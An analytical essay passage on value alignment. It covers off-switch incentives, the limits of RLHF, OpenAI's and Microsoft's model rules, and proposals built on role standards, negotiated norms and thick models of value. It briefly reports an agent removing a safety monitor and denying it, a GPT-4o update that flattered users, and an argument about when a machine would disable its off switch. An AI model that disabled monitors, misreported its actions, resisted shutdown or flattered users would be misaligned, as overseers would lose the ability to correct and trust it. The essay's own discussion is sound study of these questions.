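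Letting the machine, Rob, hear Alice's answer before he decides doesn't help. At an error rate of 2%, deferring to her is worth 39.68 to him, slightly less than the 40 he gets by booking the hotel. If he is free to ignore her answer, he loses nothing by asking, but he will book the hotel whatever she says.

Neth's other objections are to the theorem's assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly when it learns something. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might turn down free information because the information could mislead it. Revising beliefs exactly also takes so much computation that a sensible machine should allow for its own mistakes.

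Russell's idea still has some use, because a machine that is quite unsure what Ana wants has a reason to ask her even if she is wrong a third of the time. But Neth's argument undermines the promise of a proof that the machine will defer, and he adds that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if its effects were permanent.

### Leaving the switch out of the calculation

People can use an off switch without having a utility function, because they only have to press it. "The Off-Switch Game" assumes a human utility function because it tries to show that a machine whose objective is to maximize that function will have an incentive to leave the switch alone. Designers might do better to give the machine a reason to leave the switch alone that doesn't depend on human utilities.

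One proposal gives the machine incomplete preferences. Suppose the system at the chemical plant prefers producing 100 tonnes to 90 if the stopping day is the same, whether Tuesday or Friday, but has no preference between stopping on Tuesday and stopping on Friday, whatever it produces. Jamming the off switch would reduce its output by a tonne whichever day it stopped, and would otherwise affect only which day it stopped. If the system gives no weight to the timing, it has no reason to jam the switch, and the lost tonne is a reason not to.

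Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest more generally that engineers could build AI systems as tools whose preferences are coherent within a particular task but don't add up to a utility function over everything. Both ideas depend on the earlier doubts about completeness in the coherence argument, and treat incomplete preferences as a design feature. Whether training could give a very capable system such preferences, and keep them in place, is a hard question, but it isn't about human psychology. Human wishes still matter in choosing the task, because somebody has to decide that the plant should make 100 tonnes and how clean the river should be.

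### One score for every answer

Developers of language models have relied much more on RLHF than on assistance games. The method usually has three steps:

1. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to give every answer a score, r, that predicts these picks.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the way it wrote before.

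The second step needs a formula that connects scores to picks. The standard one is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the formula for noisy rationality with two options, β set to 1, and scores in place of utilities. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does not use a separate reward model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it still assumes a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well.

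The formula has no variable for who is choosing or when. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that learning rewards in this way treats preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and other people. An annotator who can't rank two answers has to pick one anyway. A joke gets the same score for a wedding speech as for a eulogy unless the prompt mentions the occasion.

Treating all annotators as one person also hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of them always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The reward model will put short answers ahead by

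ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons would give the same result whether 60% of annotators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, or every annotator is nearly indifferent and picks the short answer 60% of the time. In the second case, short answers suit everyone fairly well. In the first, a language model that fully maximizes the score will give 40% of people the wrong length every time.

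A reward model can be trained even on circular preferences. When Ana's ranking of pizza toppings varied from day to day, her usual choices between pairs formed a cycle, and she made each of them equally often. A reward model fitted to those choices gives all three toppings the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. These predictions are all wrong, but training produces no error.

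### Why it works anyway

RLHF turned awkward text predictors into assistants that people find useful, even though annotators contradict themselves and each other. This suggests that the method doesn't need each annotator to have a utility function. It only needs a score that gets most comparisons roughly right among the answers a model is likely to write.

Averaging reduces the noise in annotators' judgments. If one answer is better and each annotator picks it only 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent votes will be right about 98% of the time. Developers rarely collect that many votes on a single pair of answers, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs, so much of the noise cancels in the same way.

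Many comparisons are also easy. Almost everyone prefers a program that runs to one that crashes, and a polite answer to an insult. The utility functions people might have would rank these pairs the same way, so it matters little here that nobody can say which function is right.

Annotators often aren't reporting their own desires. When OpenAI presented the first version of its rules for its models in *Introducing the Model Spec*, it planned to use them as guidelines for the people who carry out RLHF. An annotator who follows such guidelines may mark a refusal as the better answer even though she is curious what the other one would have told her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers then treat her judgement about one rule as her preference all things considered. The complaint is fair, but using written guidelines also helps to explain RLHF's success, since people may apply a written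 standard more consistently than they can say what they want.

The penalty in the third step limits how strongly the language model optimises for the score, which matters because a poor proxy can be useful until a system optimises for it too strongly.

When most annotators share an error, collecting more votes makes the result worse. If 60% of annotators fall for a confident wrong answer, a majority vote of 101 will pick it 98% of the time. Preferring flattering answers is an error of this kind. *SpecEval* (2025), which compares models' behaviour with their developers' published rules, cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example of a gap between behaviour and rules. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively.

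Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks and situations where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. This seems like a good warning against relying on a learned score to run a city. But critics who say RLHF can't work because people have no utility functions have to explain why it works as well as it does.

### Doing what people say

People can have intentions and give instructions without having a utility function. If Ana asks for a hotel in Lisbon for under €150 a night, she has sorted hotels into those that comply and those that don't, but she doesn't need to be able to rank the ones that comply. If she changes her mind tomorrow, she can give a new instruction.

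OpenAI's current rules for its models are a more elaborate version of this. In October 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. A "chain of command" determines which instruction applies when two conflict. The chain doesn't include a utility function for humanity, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes clear that models aren't meant to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative.

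But instructions don't cover everything. Ana didn't mention that she hates noise, and the cheapest hotel is above a nightclub. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. The first of the Spec's five values is therefore faithfulness to human *intent*, and a new part of the Spec covers how models should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. So the assistant still has to judge Ana's preferences when her instructions leave something open, but only her preferences about hotels and noise, and it can check its judgement with her.

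It is harder to decide what a model should do when an instruction doesn't fit the user's deeper wishes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it. OpenAI thinks a model that follows instructions only literally is useless in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" is paternalistic. The model should raise the considerations that might change the user's mind and then let her choose, rather than treat its prediction of her choice as a decision she has made.

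This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of Fred's volition, but OpenAI leaves the final choice to Fred. The assistant can tell him that the diamond is in box B, but he still has to ask for B. That removes much of the need to know what he would conclude after reflection, but not all of it, because the assistant chooses which considerations to mention and how strongly to put them. Those choices can affect his answer as much as the wording of the disease problem affected the students' answers. Newsroom America reports a partial safeguard, which is that a model can argue for a particular view if asked, but shouldn't assume that people want this merely because it thinks they would like to hear it.

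Under the new Spec, models must also support attempts to correct them or shut them down. Because this is a rule, a model in the Off-Switch Game isn't supposed to decide whether to respect Ana's "no" by estimating how often she is wrong.

Mowshowitz thinks the five values are good ones that frequently conflict. His main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples are too easy. Several considerations support the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what OpenAI wants when honesty, care and a user's own choice conflict and somebody has to decide how much each matters. The town had to make that kind of decision about its playground and its fire station.

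Developers also have to get a model to follow the rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the new version appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, behavior an operator could object to without having consistent preferences.

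### Human control above everything else

Microsoft published a draft of its own code of conduct for AI models in September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, calling it a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes its aim as keeping humans in meaningful control of superintelligence. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

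If Microsoft means this ranking strictly, no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent it. Such a function requires continuity, which here means that some gamble between finishing the task and losing control is exactly as good as leaving the task unfinished. A strict ranking rules out any such gamble. This isn't necessarily a fault, because violating continuity doesn't expose a system to a guaranteed loss, and many people would welcome a machine that wouldn't disable its off switch for any amount of finished work.

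The ranking is hard to follow strictly because nearly everything a capable system does carries some tiny risk to human control. If each hour of work had a one-in-a-billion chance of damaging a safeguard, a system that always put control first would never start work. Microsoft presumably doesn't want that, so its engineers have to decide how small a risk a model may ignore, which is still a trade-off between control and usefulness. They also have to decide what counts as meaningful control, including whether the contented people of 2100 would have it if they still owned the off switch but never thought of using it.

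These are judgements about how much risk is acceptable and what counts as control. The company can make them without knowing how any particular user ranks her options, though users might disagree with the result.

### What a good assistant would do

A system that does what its operators intend can still harm everyone else. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, worry, for example, about trading software that follows the letter of financial regulations while exploiting gaps in them, and about AI-run companies that pursue only shareholder profit.

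In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning an AI system with the standards that suit its role. For a narrow system, these are the standards of its task. A translation program, for example, should translate a text accurately, whatever the writer would like the translation to say. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant.

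Human professionals show how this could work. Ana's accountant doesn't know whether she would rather be a lawyer or a clarinettist, but keeps her affairs confidential, asks before spending her money and refuses to hide her income. The accountant can do all this even if Ana's preferences are incomplete or change every year. Standards like these also limit the kind of influence that Ana's video feed had, since we wouldn't call an accountant good for simplifying clients' tax returns by talking them out of their ambitions.

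The accountant still has to find out some of what Ana wants, such as whether she would rather pay less tax now or have a larger pension later. Role standards reduce but don't eliminate an assistant's need to know her preferences. They can also conflict, as when a client confides something that puts another person in danger. Human professions have had a long time to work out how to handle such conflicts. An assistant that talks to millions of people at once has no close human counterpart, so its designers can't look up what a good one would do.

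### Rules that everyone can accept

Somebody therefore has to set the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate them. They reject the more obvious method of adding up everyone's preferences, because the total may not reflect what is good for people, finding the best option may take too much computation, and people have a reason to misreport what they want. Suppose Ana wants the office at 19°C, Ben at 21°C and Carol at 23°C, and an AI sets the temperature to the average of what they tell it. It picks 21°C if all three are honest, but Ana can get the 19°C she wants by claiming to want 13°C.

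People can reach an agreement without knowing anyone's utilities or having a common scale to compare them on. The parents and shopkeepers who disagree about the playground and the fire station could both accept an AI adviser that describes the two plans accurately, gives the cost of each and leaves the choice to a vote. Neither group would accept an adviser that campaigned for the other side. Each resident only has to say whether she would accept a proposed rule, not rank every possible rule. Agreements also work fairly well when tastes change. A tenant who signs a lease and then stops liking the flat is bound until the lease runs out, and can negotiate different terms next time.

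Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine many AI systems for many purposes, each following norms that people have agreed on for it, rather than one set of rules for everything. This makes agreement easier, since people can decide how an AI adviser should behave without first agreeing on the purpose of the universe.

Negotiation has its own weaknesses. Ana can exaggerate here too, by insisting that she couldn't accept anything above 19°C. The result also depends on what happens if talks fail, so a group that can threaten the others with something terrible may get far more than its share, as it could under the lottery that Arbital discusses. Somebody also has to decide who will take part, and some of the people affected may be unable to. For example, a rule about how AI systems may influence children affects people who are too young to negotiate.

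Deciding whether people "accept" a rule still requires judgements about what they want. If residents agree to a rule because they misunderstood it, or because an AI persuaded them, we would want to know whether they would still agree after thinking it over. That is a much smaller question than what humanity would want after a thousand years of reflection, but it is the same kind of question.

### Values with reasons attached

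Edelman and colleagues think both preferences and written rules leave out too much. A record of someone's preferences omits her reasons, as it did for the woman who stayed in a democracy, and treats an addiction as one more thing she wants. More is lost as the information passes between institutions. Someone joins a social network hoping for meaningful connection. The network records this as engagement, its managers see daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

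Written rules, such as the Model Spec, fail differently. Words like "harmful" or "respectful" don't come with an explanation of their purpose, so a model has to infer how to apply them. An AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who use those slurs about themselves. Developers then patch the rule, but it fails in another case.

As a remedy, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record how a person's values fit together and what reasons support them. Someone might care about honesty because it makes trust possible, or about health so that she can be there for her children. A system that knew these reasons could apply her values to situations she had never considered. In one of their examples, an assistant works out that a user who asks about health is hoping for vitality and joy rather than trying to live as long as possible.

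They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone writes. A thick model would likewise limit what counts as a value without determining which values people have. Love, responsibility and community would count as values, but passing fads and addictions would not.

A thick model would improve on counting clicks, and it doesn't need a utility function, because reasons can support a value without fixing how much it weighs against every other. But the comparison with grammar understates what the model has to determine. Edelman and colleagues object that economists who correct people's preferences need an outside standard for which choices to remove, but anyone who builds a thick model needs a standard too. Compulsive scrolling is an easy case. Someone who works 80 hours a week is a harder one, because she may be devoted to her work or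 unable to stop, and might describe herself either way depending on the day. Edelman and colleagues would have us look at her reasons and at whether she endorses them on reflection. That is sensible advice for a friend, who has known her for years and can be wrong without doing much harm. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples, so nobody yet knows how well a machine would do at it.
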